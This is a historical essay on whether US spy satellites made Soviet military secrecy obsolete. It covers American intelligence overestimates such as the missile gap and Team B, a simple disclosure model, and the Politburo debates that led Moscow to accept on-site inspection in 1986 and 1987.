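American analysts seem to have made a similar error about Soviet intentions. Contractors who interviewed former Soviet officials concluded that the analysts had tended to overestimate Soviet aggressiveness and underestimate how far Soviet leaders were deterred from using nuclear weapons, according to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*.

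### What Moscow knew about the satellites

Soviet leaders knew that satellites were watching. According to a Russian account in The Black Vault, an online archive of government documents, the Soviet Union began tracking objects in space in the early 1960s in response to the arrival of military satellites. The trackers started with telescopes and plotting boards and later added the radars built to warn of missile attack. The Space Review describes how American engineers put receivers on some satellites to find out whether Soviet radars were following them. In 1974 a writer in the journal of the Soviet Union's institute for American studies wrote that verification by national means was done mainly by satellite.

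Soviet forces used this knowledge to hide. Harris describes a Soviet warning system, OMEGA, which protected units against observation and interception. When the first Hexagon satellite flew, American eavesdroppers found that the Soviets had immediately entered its basic mission and the width of the strip it photographed into OMEGA. Soviet conversations suggested they had known about the satellite beforehand. Harris mentions the episode while discussing American contractors' reliance on ordinary telephone lines, which Soviet intelligence could intercept. He reads SALT I as not forbidding OMEGA, because it was already in use when the two governments signed.

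Soviet knowledge of the KH-11 seems to have been poorer at first. According to a document in the CIA archive, an American court convicted William Kampiles, a former CIA employee, in November 1978 of selling a top-secret manual for a working photographic satellite. A press report from that month, *Soviets Learned of Spy Satellite From U.S. Manual*, identifies the satellite as the KH-11. According to its sources, Soviet forces had been moving some weapons out of view when the satellite passed over since the sale. Many intelligence specialists thought this was a direct result of the manual. If so, the Soviets had previously left those weapons in the open because they didn't know what the KH-11 could do.

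In 1978 the Soviet armed forces apparently learned how much American satellites could see, and responded by hiding more. This is a problem for the satellite argument, which assumes that a government in that position will conclude that secrecy is no longer worth the trouble. Hiding was still possible for weapons that could move, because satellites follow predictable orbits and such weapons needed cover for only a short time, but it was not much use for silos.

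Soviet officials could also judge American knowledge from what the Americans told them. The American side did most of the describing at the SALT talks, and Harris quotes a negotiator who complained that the Soviets were learning a great deal about American programmes and offering only general statements in return. Harris worried more that such talks let Soviet intelligence discover which of its concealment measures were working, because the Americans revealed that they had found a weapon when they brought it up. Published counts helped in the same way, since any Soviet staff officer who knew the true number of SS-20s could compare it with Lord Belstead's.

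By the mid-1980s, Soviet commanders had good reason to think the Americans knew the position of every silo, bomber base and submarine port. The old Soviet objection that inspectors would pick out targets had therefore lost most of its force for those sites. It still applied to mobile missiles away from their bases, which were protected because any photograph of them was soon out of date. Satellites had reduced the value of secrecy much less for stored missiles, warheads, factories and the quality of weapons, and very little for plans.

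The INF Treaty gave inspectors access to missile bases that satellites had been photographing for years, but also to storage depots and a missile factory, where they had much more to learn. Satellite photography cannot explain why the Soviet Union was willing to open the depots. A simpler explanation is that it had agreed to destroy the missiles inside them, and an enemy gains little from knowing the number and location of missiles that will soon be scrapped.

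## How secrecy distorted Western estimates

The second premise of the satellite argument is that secrecy led Western governments to overestimate Soviet forces and to arm against the overestimate. This fits the American intelligence forecast of 1957 but not that of 1964. In December 1957, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union could have up to 500 intercontinental missiles in place by mid-1961, but it had four. In October 1964, they forecast between 400 and 700 for mid-1970, but it had 1,371.

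Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* records both of these forecasts and many more. Garthoff worked on such estimates at the CIA in the late 1950s, and he judges the CIA less harshly than the Air Force.

### Why ignorance led to high estimates

According to Garthoff, no one asked the estimators directly whether the United States should prepare for the most likely threat or the most dangerous one. They often leaned towards the most dangerous one, because they thought an underestimate could bring defeat while an overestimate would only mean buying too much insurance. Between 1946 and 1952 they repeatedly described what a Soviet attack could do 18 months or two years ahead, then moved the date later as it approached.

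An estimate that combines several cautious assumptions of this kind is much less likely to be right than any one of them. Suppose the size of a missile force depends on how many factories are working, how soon they start and how fast crews can build launch sites. If an analyst assumes a value for each that has only a one in five chance of being right, and the three are independent, the chance that all three are right is one in 125. Chelimsky (1993), in *The U.S. Nuclear Triad*, described a similar case to the Senate on behalf of the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress. From the late 1970s many Americans feared a "window of vulnerability", a period when Soviet missiles could destroy American ones in their silos. Chelimsky found that the claim combined the highest estimates of the Soviet missiles' accuracy, explosive power and reliability.

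Analysts could also get into trouble for a reassuring estimate. In January 1960 Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, told two Senate committees that the Soviet missile programme was proceeding at a measured pace. Senator Lyndon Johnson asked why the agencies had changed the standard they used, and the committees' counsel questioned Dulles until after half past five. Nearly thirty years later Douglas MacEachin, who ran the CIA's Soviet analysis, told Congress that his office had never studied whether the Soviet system might transform itself. If it had, he said, he would not have published the study, because "people would have been calling for my head" (Fischer 1999, *At Cold War's End*).

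The armed services had budgets at stake in these estimates. In June 1961 the main text of the agencies' joint estimate put the number of Soviet launchers ready that summer at 50 to 100. Army and Navy intelligence thought there were "a few", and the Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles of its own, thought there were at least 120. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a CIA history, counts 36 dissenting footnotes in the previous year's estimate and says they suited the services' short-term interests.

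Some officials also treated missing evidence as a sign of concealment. In 1976 Team B, a panel of outside critics the CIA had invited to write a rival estimate, considered whether the Soviet Union could detect submarines without using sound. American intelligence had found no sign of such a system, and Team B found that absence ominous.

### When silence means the worst

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 when it makes sense to assume the worst about someone who discloses nothing. They considered sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do. A seller with high-quality goods will prove it, so buyers learn to assume that a seller who proves nothing has goods of the lowest quality.

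The same reasoning applies to missiles. Suppose a state has 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 of them, and its rival considers each number equally likely. The rival arms against the average of the numbers it still thinks possible. The state wants the rival to arm as little as possible. It can show its missiles, and doing so has no drawback in itself.

| Numbers at which the state would stay silent | Rival's estimate if it stays silent | Numbers at which it would now rather show its missiles |
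|---|---|---|
| 100, 200, 300, 400, 500 | 300 | 100, 200 |
| 300, 400, 500 | 400 | 300 |
| 400, 500 | 450 | 400 |
| 500 | 500 | none |

A state with 100 or 200 missiles is better off showing them than letting its rival assume it has 300. Once the rival expects this, it raises its estimate for any state that stays silent to 400, so a state with 300 also gains by disclosing its total. The same reasoning then applies to a state with 400. Only a state with 500 has nothing to gain from disclosure, so the rival takes silence to mean 500.

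In this example the rival is right, because only a state with 500 missiles stays silent. Secrecy leads to an overestimate when a state with 100 missiles stays silent for some other reason and the rival does not allow for it.

The most obvious such reason is that disclosure does harm. Suppose the rival estimates that a state has 300 missiles, and showing the missiles would hurt the state as much as if that estimate rose by another 300. A state with only 100 missiles would then keep quiet, as would a state with any other number, so the rival should keep its original estimate. Soviet officials had been saying since 1955 that openness would give the US Air Force a list of targets. An American who believed them had little reason to treat their silence as evidence of a large arsenal.

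Other states must also be able to check disclosures, since otherwise every state would claim to have only 100 missiles. And the state must want to look less threatening. If states want to look strong instead, one with 500 missiles shows them first, then one with 400, and eventually others assume that any state that stays silent has 100. A weak state that wants to look strong therefore has to make claims that nobody can check.

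### The bomber gap and the missile gap

Between 1955 and 1957 American intelligence agencies projected that the Soviet Union would have 700 to 800 heavy bombers able to reach the United States. It never had more than 150, not counting about 50 used as tankers. The CIA at first accepted the Air Force's projections, then revised them after U-2 aircraft photographed the bomber factories, and by 1958 the supposed "bomber gap" had disappeared. In the same years the agencies expected the Soviet force of medium bombers, which threatened mainly Europe, to level off at about 700, but by 1960 it was more than twice that size.

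By then, missiles were causing new alarm. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, the SS-6, and in October it used the same rocket to launch Sputnik. Parkinson and Potter compare the agencies' February 1960 forecast with what later analysis found.

| Launchers in the middle of the year | 1961 | 1962 | 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint forecast | 140 to 200 | 250 to 350 | 350 to 450 |
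| Air Force forecast | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| Actual number | 4 | 38 | 91 |

The analysts' main mistake was to assume that the Soviet Union would deploy the SS-6 widely because it kept testing the missile. But the SS-6 was bulky and used fuel that could not stay in the missile for long. In about 1958 Soviet leaders seem to have decided to build very few and wait for a better missile, but the Americans did not know about the decision.

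American analysts noticed that they could not find the Soviet missiles. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only the test range at Tyuratam. U-2s had not flown over large parts of the country, so the missing sites could have been in those areas. CIA analysts were uneasy with this explanation. American contractors' experience suggested that a force of 500 missiles might need as many as half a million construction workers, and there was no sign of such a workforce. The Air Force concluded that American intelligence was missing the evidence, and that August it raised its forecast for mid-1963 from 640 to 700.

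Corona returned its first usable photographs the same month. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told them that the missile gap was a hoax. Better satellite photographs that summer showed launch complexes under construction and that many suspected areas were empty. In September the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, according to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

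Satellite photographs gave good coverage of only a little more than half of the territory where missiles were most likely to be, but a large programme could hardly have fitted into the rest. The Air Force still dissented, but it cut its estimate of the launchers ready in mid-1961 from at least 120, the figure it had given in June, to about 50. Some estimates were still partisan, but the photographs kept them closer to the truth.

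American secrecy had prolonged the public alarm. President Eisenhower wanted to limit military spending, and Muszyński-Sulima argues that Eisenhower sought overhead photographs partly to convince Congress that the country was not vulnerable to a surprise attack. But the U-2 was secret until the Soviets shot one down, so he could not show its pictures to the public. Joseph Alsop, a newspaper columnist who had promoted the missile gap, reported the lower figures four days after the agencies adopted them.

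### Khrushchev's bluff

Khrushchev had encouraged the mistake. On 5 February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles", and a CIA paper that June accepted this as fact. A 1989 CIA review of the agency's forecasts, which Garthoff selected for publication, says analysts also took seriously his boast that missiles would be "turned out like sausages". According to Penkovsky, Khrushchev was more interested in appearing to have a huge missile programme than in having one.

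The economists' reasoning implies that a leader who wanted to look strong but refused to show his missiles probably had few. This inference was less reliable in practice because SS-6 launch sites were vulnerable, so even a leader with many missiles would have had reason to hide them.

Khrushchev's fear of a first strike and his boasting both required secrecy, and Western overestimates were part of what he wanted. In the earlier formula for the value of openness, G (the gain from correcting a rival's overestimate) would have been negative. The second premise was therefore true in 1960, at least for estimates, and Khrushchev had a reason to keep inspectors out.

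It is less clear that Khrushchev profited from his missile bluff. In 1959 NATO refused to give way to his six-month deadline for a German peace treaty, and the United States was soon building missiles much faster than the Soviet Union. After Corona satellites exposed the bluff, his successors could not easily repeat it with anything as visible as a missile silo.

Khrushchev was more truthful about troop numbers. In January 1960 he announced that the Soviet armed forces had 3,624,000 men and that he would cut them by a third. The American estimate was 4,325,000. Dulles ordered a new study, in which the CIA asked the American armed services to justify their figures in detail, and in many cases they could not. In May the agencies agreed that Khrushchev's number was "substantially correct". The disclosure corrected an overestimate of about 700,000 men because the Americans had enough evidence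 of their own to check his figure.

### The build-up the estimates missed

After 1961, satellites gave the agencies accurate counts of the Soviet missiles in place, but their longer-range forecasts were now too low, whereas earlier estimates had been too high. In 1963 they expected 400 to 700 launchers by 1969, but the actual number that year was 858. In 1965 they raised their forecast for 1970 to only 500 to 800, little more than half of the true figure. Even the Air Force's 1964 dissent, which predicted 600 to 900, was too low.

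The analysts assumed that Soviet leaders wanted enough missiles to deter an attack, and that a few hundred would be enough. In the 1964 estimate, they concluded without dissent that the Soviet Union would not try to match the number of American missiles and bombers. The assumption was odd, as Garthoff points out, because the United States was also mainly concerned with deterrence and had decided to build more than a thousand missiles.

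They had made a similar mistake about the medium-range missiles aimed at Europe and Asia. In 1960 they thought the Soviet Union would want about 250 launchers, and it eventually built 709. Yet in the late 1960s they forecast that it might deploy as many as 7,000 launchers for missile defence, which was far more than it ever built, and a treaty soon limited it to 100.

Secrecy made all of these errors possible, but whether an estimate was too high or too low depended on what analysts believed Soviet leaders wanted. In the late 1950s, analysts expected Soviet leaders to give priority to weapons that could reach the United States, and their forecasts were too high. By the mid-1960s, they expected Soviet leaders to settle for fewer such weapons than the Americans had, and their forecasts were too low.

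### Team B and the 1980s

By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States, and the earlier low forecasts led critics to accuse the CIA of complacency. Members of the president's intelligence advisory board pressed for an outside panel, and in 1976 George Bush, then the director of central intelligence, agreed. The panel, known as Team B, had access to the same evidence as the official estimators. It concluded that within ten years the Soviet Union might well expect to have enough military superiority to challenge vital Western interests directly.

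Many of Team B's specific claims were wrong. It expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but the actual number was 235. It expected a mobile missile defence system that never appeared, and it worried about the SS-16, a mobile missile that the Soviet Union never deployed. The Los Angeles Times (1993) mocked Team B for assuming that nothing would go wrong for the Soviet Union.

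The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits Team B with changing how the CIA assessed the Soviet threat, partly by warning against mirror-imaging, the habit of assuming that an opponent thinks as Americans do. The warning was fair, since mirror-imaging had contributed to the low forecasts of the 1960s. But Garthoff finds that nearly all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate were mistaken, and that its corrections always made the threat look greater. He also doubts that Team B had much influence on later estimates. Those estimates did rate Soviet missiles as more accurate, but because of missile tests in 1977 and 1978.

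The official forecasts were too high in those years as well. In 1975 the agencies predicted that the Soviet Union would replace more than 90 per cent of its long-range missiles and bombers within ten years, but it replaced fewer than 60 per cent. The CIA's review found that every annual estimate from 1974 to 1986 overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernize its forces. Of 17 weapons that the agencies had forecast since 1970, ten arrived late and only one early. American satellites were better than ever, but they could not show Soviet production schedules or the technical problems that would delay production.

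Soviet leaders could have published their plans, but no one could have checked them. The economists' result therefore does not apply to the overestimates that persisted after the satellites. Arms control partly made up for the lack of verifiable plans, because a state can agree to limit what it builds and let others count the weapons. According to the CIA's review, the SALT limits made forecasts of missile and bomber numbers accurate throughout the 1970s. After the United States failed to ratify SALT II, signed in 1979, analysts stopped assuming its limits would hold, and their forecasts of Soviet warheads rose well above the true figures.

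The Pentagon's public claims went further. From 1981 it published *Soviet Military Power*, an illustrated survey of Soviet weapons. In the 1985 edition, it warned that the Soviet Union could have prototype laser weapons in space by the late 1980s. According to The National Interest's *How the Pentagon Exaggerated Russia's Cold War Super Weapons*, American visitors to the laser site at Sary Shagan in 1989 found nothing that looked like a weapon. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Exposing the Truth* still presents the series favourably, as a way of disclosing weapons programmes that the Soviet government denied.

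An internal CIA memo, *Unclassified Statement on Soviet Strategic Defense*, expressed doubt that another pamphlet of this kind would help, partly because "the Pentagon just doesn't have the credibility needed". According to the memo, the real problem was getting the administration to "sell the story" in the material it had already released.

### Estimates and weapons

The memo and the window of vulnerability both support the objection that American politics would have inflated the threat whatever Moscow revealed. Chelimsky found that those who warned of the window had overlooked the submarines and bombers that could retaliate after an attack on the silos, and had ignored the American systems that would give warning of an attack. Soviet openness could not have supplied these facts, because they were about American forces.

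Some evidence suggests that overestimates changed what the United States built. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* argues that the scare opened the way for the MX and Trident II missiles and eventually for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defence programme. The B-2 bomber is probably a better example, because its designers were responding to a particular forecast of Soviet air defences. Chelimsky reports that the Soviet Union never deployed the defences the bomber was meant to get past. Twenty B-2s were to cost $44.4 billion.

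But American programmes often continued after the estimates that had justified them no longer applied. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the Air Force proposed using the B-2 in conventional wars. Supporters of the MX missile had argued that it was needed because existing silos were vulnerable, yet in 1983 a presidential commission recommended putting it in those silos. Early the next year the agencies lowered their estimate of Soviet missile accuracy, which removed much of the worry about the silos, and the United States deployed the MX anyway.

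The 1960s are even harder to reconcile with the second premise. The agencies abandoned their belief in a missile gap in September 1961, but the United States added 1,060 long-range missiles and bombers from 1963 to 1967. The earlier alarm may partly explain this build-up. The United States then stopped adding launchers, just as the Soviet build-up was accelerating, because it had found that it could stay ahead more effectively by putting several warheads on each missile. In 1980 it had about 9,200 long-range warheads to the Soviet Union's 6,000.

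Overestimates therefore seem to have changed the arguments for American weapons more than the number built, with the B-2 as the clearest exception. A Soviet leader who corrected them could expect to take some good arguments away from the Pentagon, but he could not count on it to buy many fewer missiles.

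## What Soviet leaders said about secrecy and inspection

Gorbachev does not seem to have counted on it either. On 26 February 1987 he warned the Politburo not to expect "a militarily weaker opponent" if arms reductions succeeded, according to notes of the meeting, the Politburo's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments* (1987). He said the United States was interested only in power, so the competition would continue in any case. He is therefore unlikely to have admitted inspectors mainly in the hope that better-informed Americans would buy fewer weapons.

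The third premise of the satellite argument is that Soviet leaders believed the other two and acted on them. Notes like these are the best evidence for this, because they record what the leaders told each other while they were still deciding. Public statements are a poorer guide to motives, since officials chose them partly for their effect on foreigners and on rivals at home. Memoirs are weaker still, because their authors knew how things had turned out and had reputations to protect. Notes are also the scarcest of the three. Savranskaya and Blanton report in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* that the General Staff's archives are still closed. The military's side of the debate therefore survives mostly in memoirs, interviews and newspaper articles.

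### The Politburo debate of August 1986

The Soviet government announced in January 1986 that it was ready for on-site inspection, but *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference* (Hotta, 2021) finds that its diplomacy changed little at first. The early offers also posed fairly little risk to Soviet secrecy. In February, General Nikolai Chervov of the General Staff said on West Berlin television that international inspectors could watch the Soviet Union destroy its European SS-20s if NATO matched the move, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (February 1986). Those inspectors would have seen missiles that were about to be scrapped, while Western governments at the Stockholm conference wanted inspectors to visit working Soviet divisions.

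In the late summer of 1986, Eduard Shevardnadze, who had replaced Gromyko as foreign minister in 1985, began to argue openly with the military about inspection. Coe and Vaynman write that he thought the American demands "harmless enough". They rely on the historian Robert Service for this and for their account of the debate that followed.

The Politburo discussed the matter in August. Grinevsky, who led the Soviet delegation in Stockholm, argued that inspection would benefit the Soviet Union because its own inspectors would learn important things about American forces. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, objected that foreign inspectors would find the Soviet divisions in Europe weak and disorganized and would "see all that shame". The political members of the Politburo overruled him.

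Grinevsky's argument was about what Moscow could learn, not how little it had left to hide. In the earlier formula for the value of openness, his point belongs in T, the gain from a treaty, because Soviet inspectors could visit NATO's bases only if NATO's inspectors could visit Soviet ones. The argument is slightly surprising, because in 1951 the CIA had expected the United States to gain more than the Soviet Union from what inspectors noticed incidentally, since Soviet society was so closed. But Grinevsky had sceptics to win over and presumably chose the argument he thought would work. If reformers commonly believed that summer that American satellites had already seen everything, this was a good occasion to say so, but nobody does in Coe and Vaynman's account.

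Akhromeyev's objection is harder to reconcile with the satellite argument. He evidently believed that the disorder of his units was still a secret. If secrecy was inflating Western estimates, inspectors who reported that Soviet divisions were badly run would have helped Moscow, but Akhromeyev thought such a discovery would hurt it. Khrushchev had reasoned in much the same way in 1955. By 1986, however, the country had tens of thousands of warheads, and a disorganized division in East Germany was unlikely to invite an attack. The word "shame" suggests that Akhromeyev was at least partly worried about embarrassment.

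Coe and Vaynman conclude that the political leaders expected inspection to embarrass the military without much affecting the balance of power. This expectation resembles the weak form of the satellite argument, in which openness does little harm, but the leaders held it for a different reason. The satellite argument depends on a high p, the chance that the rival already knows the secret. The Politburo seems to have accepted that inspectors would learn something new and decided that it would not matter much, which means a low V.

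Akhromeyev then had to announce the policy he had opposed. At the end of August, the Soviet government took the unusual step of sending him to Stockholm to declare that it would accept inspection of its territory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tough Security Issues Remain, but Optimism Marks Last Days of Stockholm Talks*. Soviet negotiators still insisted that inspectors use aircraft supplied and flown by the host country, and NATO worried that a host might obstruct an inspection by supplying a defective plane, according to a September edition of the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986). Eleven days before the deadline, Moscow called Grinevsky and his military adviser home for urgent consultations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Recalls Top Negotiators From Stockholm Security Talks*. Under the final agreement, as Kokeyev and Androsov describe it, a government had no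 right to refuse an inspection and had to answer a request within 24 hours and admit the inspectors within 36.

Hotta attributes the outcome to an alliance between Gorbachev, Shevardnadze and the diplomat on the spot, who overcame opposition from the KGB and the military. This explains how the supporters of inspection won, but it doesn't settle why they wanted inspection.

### Why inspection came to look safe

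Soviet agencies studied the risks of inspection during these years. Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov report in their 1995 book on Soviet arms control decisions that, by the second round of INF talks (1985 to 1987), a number of agencies had concluded that the earlier fears were exaggerated. This is probably the closest thing to official support for the claim that openness no longer carried much risk, although it comes from a later account and not from the studies themselves.

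The agencies' reasons matter because satellites are only one possible explanation. According to Savel'yev and Detinov, Soviet officials had feared that inspectors would discover the "strengths, weaknesses, and vital characteristics of Soviet weapons". Satellite images were a poor guide to such things, so even good satellites should not have removed this fear.

The fear may have faded because the Americans found ways to limit what inspectors would learn. The Soviet factory that had made the banned SS-20 was still making the SS-25, a permitted missile with an identical first stage. Inspectors would have learned a lot about the SS-25 by opening every canister that left the factory, so American engineers designed an X-ray device that measured the second stage through the closed canister. That measurement was enough to tell the two missiles apart. Coe and Vaynman think such devices helped persuade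 Soviet negotiators that the risk was low. Soviet officials took the limits seriously enough to complain later that the device's images were several centimetres larger than the agreement allowed.

Some Soviet leaders had also stopped expecting an attack. On 18 January 1986 Anatoly Chernyaev, one of the reformers around Gorbachev, wrote in his diary that Gorbachev seemed determined to end the arms race and had recognized that this carried no risk, "because no one will attack us even if we disarm totally". At the Politburo meeting in February 1987, Gorbachev said that a war with Britain or France was impossible. A map of Soviet bases is much less dangerous if the state that has it is not going to attack them. If Khrushchev had believed in 1955 that no one would attack, he could have accepted Eisenhower's Open Skies plan before there were any satellites.

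Gorbachev was sometimes less calm. Savranskaya and Blanton quote him calling the American Pershing II missiles in Europe "a gun pressed to our temple". But his fear of these missiles was a reason to admit inspectors, because a treaty could remove the missiles and the Americans would not sign one without inspection.

The notes of the February 1987 meeting support this emphasis on the treaty. The Politburo was deciding whether to negotiate separately on intermediate-range missiles, which it had so far tied to agreements on long-range missiles and space weapons. The day before, Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev had urged him to sign a separate treaty soon if he wanted a larger agreement before President Reagan left office. At the meeting, Yegor Ligachev, a senior Politburo member, argued that giving up the missiles would not weaken Soviet defences and would win much public support. Anatoly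 Dobrynin, the former ambassador to Washington, considered the question mainly political. The notes contain nothing about spy satellites, secrecy or inspection.

According to the notes, nobody at the meeting mentioned the value of openness. That proves little by itself, since the meeting was not about verification. But within weeks, in late March, the Soviet leaders offered inspection "anytime anywhere" through their negotiators.

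The offer was at least partly serious. Papers left by Vitaly Kataev, who worked on Soviet negotiating positions, show that the government was interested in inspecting missile factories when it prepared for the Reykjavik summit of October 1986. Coe and Vaynman cite the papers as evidence that it seriously considered such inspections, though they suspect that some of the Soviet proposals were bluffs. In 1987 Yuli Vorontsov, the head of the Soviet delegation at the INF talks, said publicly that the Americans wanted to send inspectors only to the factory gates, while the Soviet side would also let them inside.

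### The reformers' case against secrecy

Soviet officials began to attack secrecy publicly in 1988. That September, Vladimir Rubanov, a department head at the KGB's research institute, argued against the "cult of secrecy" in *Kommunist*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal. *Glasnost and Secrecy in the Soviet Military* (Tsypkin 1990), a study for the Pentagon, summarizes his article point by point.

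Rubanov argued that opponents of disarmament were using the lack of information about Soviet forces to speed up the arms race. This is close to the second premise, although he blamed deliberate disinformation more than honest mistakes. Secrecy also deprived Soviet diplomats and journalists of the figures they needed to answer Western claims, and it made the Western peace movement harder to mobilize. He thought less secrecy would also speed up scientific research, which would eventually improve Soviet weapons. This benefit would have existed even if Western governments had estimated Soviet forces perfectly.

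Rubanov still saw some value in military secrets. He wrote that secrecy had a legitimate place as long as the world remained divided between socialism and capitalism. He proposed "equal secrecy", under which the Soviet Union would be about as open as the major Western powers. If it went further, "moral advantages" and the support of progressive opinion abroad would compensate it. Rubanov therefore still thought the Soviet Union would give something up by being more open, but it would have had little to lose if American satellites had already exposed its secrets.

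Shevardnadze went further in a speech to the UN General Assembly that autumn. He reminded the delegates that the American defence secretary had sat at the controls of a top-secret Soviet bomber and that the chief of the Soviet General Staff had toured an equally secret American base. He said such visits showed that "the elimination of secrecy is becoming a factor of security". In the passage that Kokeyev and Androsov quote, he based this on the conviction that war could no longer achieve political goals, and he did not mention satellites. If war could no longer achieve those goals, a state had less use for military advantages, including those it gained through secrecy.

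Shevardnadze was more critical of his own side in his 1991 memoirs, where he wrote that the old opposition to inspection had been "basically an effort to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies". Coe and Vaynman take him to mean weaknesses that threatened the positions of Soviet officials, rather than ones the United States could exploit in a war. This fits Akhromeyev's worry about shame. But Shevardnadze had by then spent years quarrelling with the generals and had an obvious interest in presenting their objections as self-serving.

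Kokeyev and Androsov gave the clearest Soviet version of the second premise in 1990. They wrote that secrecy had brought only "seeming" gains but had done real harm by creating distrust, isolation and the "image of the enemy". Concealment, they added, made it harder to check compliance with treaties and often led to decisions based on the "worst version", which means almost the same as a worst-case estimate. They did not say whose decisions these were, but the context suggests those of foreign governments trying to judge what the Soviet Union was doing.

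The General Staff made a milder version of the same argument. In September 1988 its deputy chief, Colonel General Makhmut Gareyev, announced that the Staff would declassify a good deal of information about the size, composition and equipment of the armed forces. He told a Soviet weekly that this would help build mutual confidence and a constructive dialogue with the United States, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Plans to Ease Armed Forces Secrecy*. Further disclosures would depend on progress with NATO.

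These statements show that by 1988 influential Soviet officials believed secrecy was damaging relations with the West. They are weaker evidence of why Soviet leaders agreed to admit inspectors, because those decisions came earlier. The Politburo accepted inspection of troops in August 1986, and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in December 1987. Officials who had taken part in the change of policy, or worked for people who had, may have found the best arguments for it afterwards.

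Gorbachev heard a related argument before he signed. In March 1987 Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, told him that Europeans felt threatened by the Soviet military posture in Europe, combined with memories of the invasions of Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. Savranskaya and Blanton report that this impressed him and that he mentioned it repeatedly when the Politburo discussed military doctrine. Thatcher was complaining about things everyone could see, so inspectors could not have done much to reassure her. But the episode shows that Gorbachev was willing to believe that Soviet behaviour caused Western fear, which is part of what the second premise requires.

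### The military's reply

Soviet officers answered the reformers in the press. On 11 May 1989 *Krasnaya Zvezda*, the defence ministry's newspaper, published V. Doronin's article "Perestroika, Glasnost ... Espionage", which warned that the American Defense Intelligence Agency was exploiting the new openness, including the inspections under the INF Treaty. Doronin argued that the Americans wanted human sources because satellites and other technical means could not reveal enough about the quality and morale of soldiers or about weapons still being designed.

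He was right about the limits of satellites. His argument also explains why Soviet officers could know that American satellites were watching their bases and still dislike inspectors, who, unlike satellites, can talk to people. Tsypkin thinks contact between Soviet and American personnel may have worried the Soviet military more than anything inspectors would see at the missile sites. He traces some of this fear to the purges of the late 1930s, when Stalin's police accused tens of thousands of officers of spying for foreign powers. Later generations of officers learned that it was safest to disclose nothing.

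In July 1989, Major General A. I. Losev, the head of the General Staff's map department, opposed releasing maps at a scale of 1:100,000 (one centimetre to the kilometre) or in greater detail. He said that a foreign power would find such maps difficult and expensive to make, and that without them it could not determine the exact positions of objects in satellite photographs.

This repeated the 1955 objection that openness would help the Americans aim. Losev's distinction is valid, because a photograph of a building does not automatically give its coordinates. But the United States had been aiming missiles at Soviet silos for many years without his maps, so the maps can have added little for the most important targets. He also defended keeping some eighteenth-century maps secret on military grounds, which suggests he was not weighing each case very carefully.

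Major General I. Ustinov of the KGB told a newspaper that October about many instances of American intelligence gathering by technical means. He concluded that ministries, workers and scientists must follow the secrecy rules without any deviation, although the satellite argument implies that much of the secrecy had become pointless. Soviet forces had apparently drawn the same lesson as Ustinov from the KH-11 satellite in 1978.

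In November 1989 the chief military censor, Major General S. Filimonov, had opened more than 150 garrisons to the press but still listed the location of military units as secret, although garrisons were among the easiest things for a satellite to find. In December the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, called for "the maximum possible openness" in military affairs between East and West, but his own subordinates in the General Staff, which included Filimonov's office, were slow to carry this out. In 1990 the navy's monthly journal, *Morskoy Sbornik*, published an attack on nearly every activity that might give the West accurate information about Soviet forces, including foreign visits and freer emigration.

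### Who said that satellites had made secrecy obsolete?

Tsypkin writes that Doronin's article implicitly answered a notion "present in 'the new thinking'", Gorbachev's approach to foreign policy. According to this notion, satellites and other technical means had made secrecy itself obsolete. This is the first premise almost word for word. But Tsypkin gives no name, date or reference for it, although he documents most of his other claims. He may have been summarizing a view common in Moscow, or he may have inferred it from the article he took to be a reply.

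The nearest Soviet equivalent comes from an official review of secrecy that began in about 1988. The KGB, the foreign ministry, the state planning commission and the body that coordinated the defence industry all took part. They found that each industrial ministry decided what to classify, usually on the advice of its lower-level managers, and mostly ignored the rules for declassifying outdated information. No single body was responsible for secrecy policy as a whole. Information could easily stay classified after there was no longer any value in keeping it secret, because no official was responsible for checking whether the Americans already knew it.

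The review recommended, among other reforms, declassifying information that was unlikely to stay secret. This recommendation applies the logic of the first premise to secrets in general, but Tsypkin's summary does not connect it with satellites. The participants finished only at the end of 1989, more than three years after the Stockholm agreement, and the government could not apply their recommendations consistently until it had a law on state secrets.

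A Los Angeles Times report on Gareyev's announcement made the connection more directly. It noted that satellites had already shown Washington where most of the missiles covered by the INF Treaty were made, stored and deployed, whereas Soviet citizens learned this only when their government published the treaty. The point about Washington seems to have been the reporter's, not Gareyev's. A member of the official Soviet Peace Committee in Volgograd said it had been "rather a shock" to discover that a local factory made SS-20 launchers. The committee had always told visitors that the city had no part in making nuclear weapons. In 1987, this kind of secrecy still worked on Soviet citizens, who had no access to satellite images.

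No one makes the argument in the August 1986 debate as Coe and Vaynman recount it, or in the notes of February 1987. This is weaker evidence than a search of complete minutes would be. *V Politbyuro TsK KPSS* (Chernyaev, Veber and Medvedev 2008), the largest published collection of notes from Gorbachev's Politburo, is compiled from records that three participants kept and is not a verbatim transcript. Chernyaev explains in the preface that the notes usually leave out some agenda items and that the book contains only about a third of a larger collection. A passing remark about American satellites could easily have gone unrecorded.

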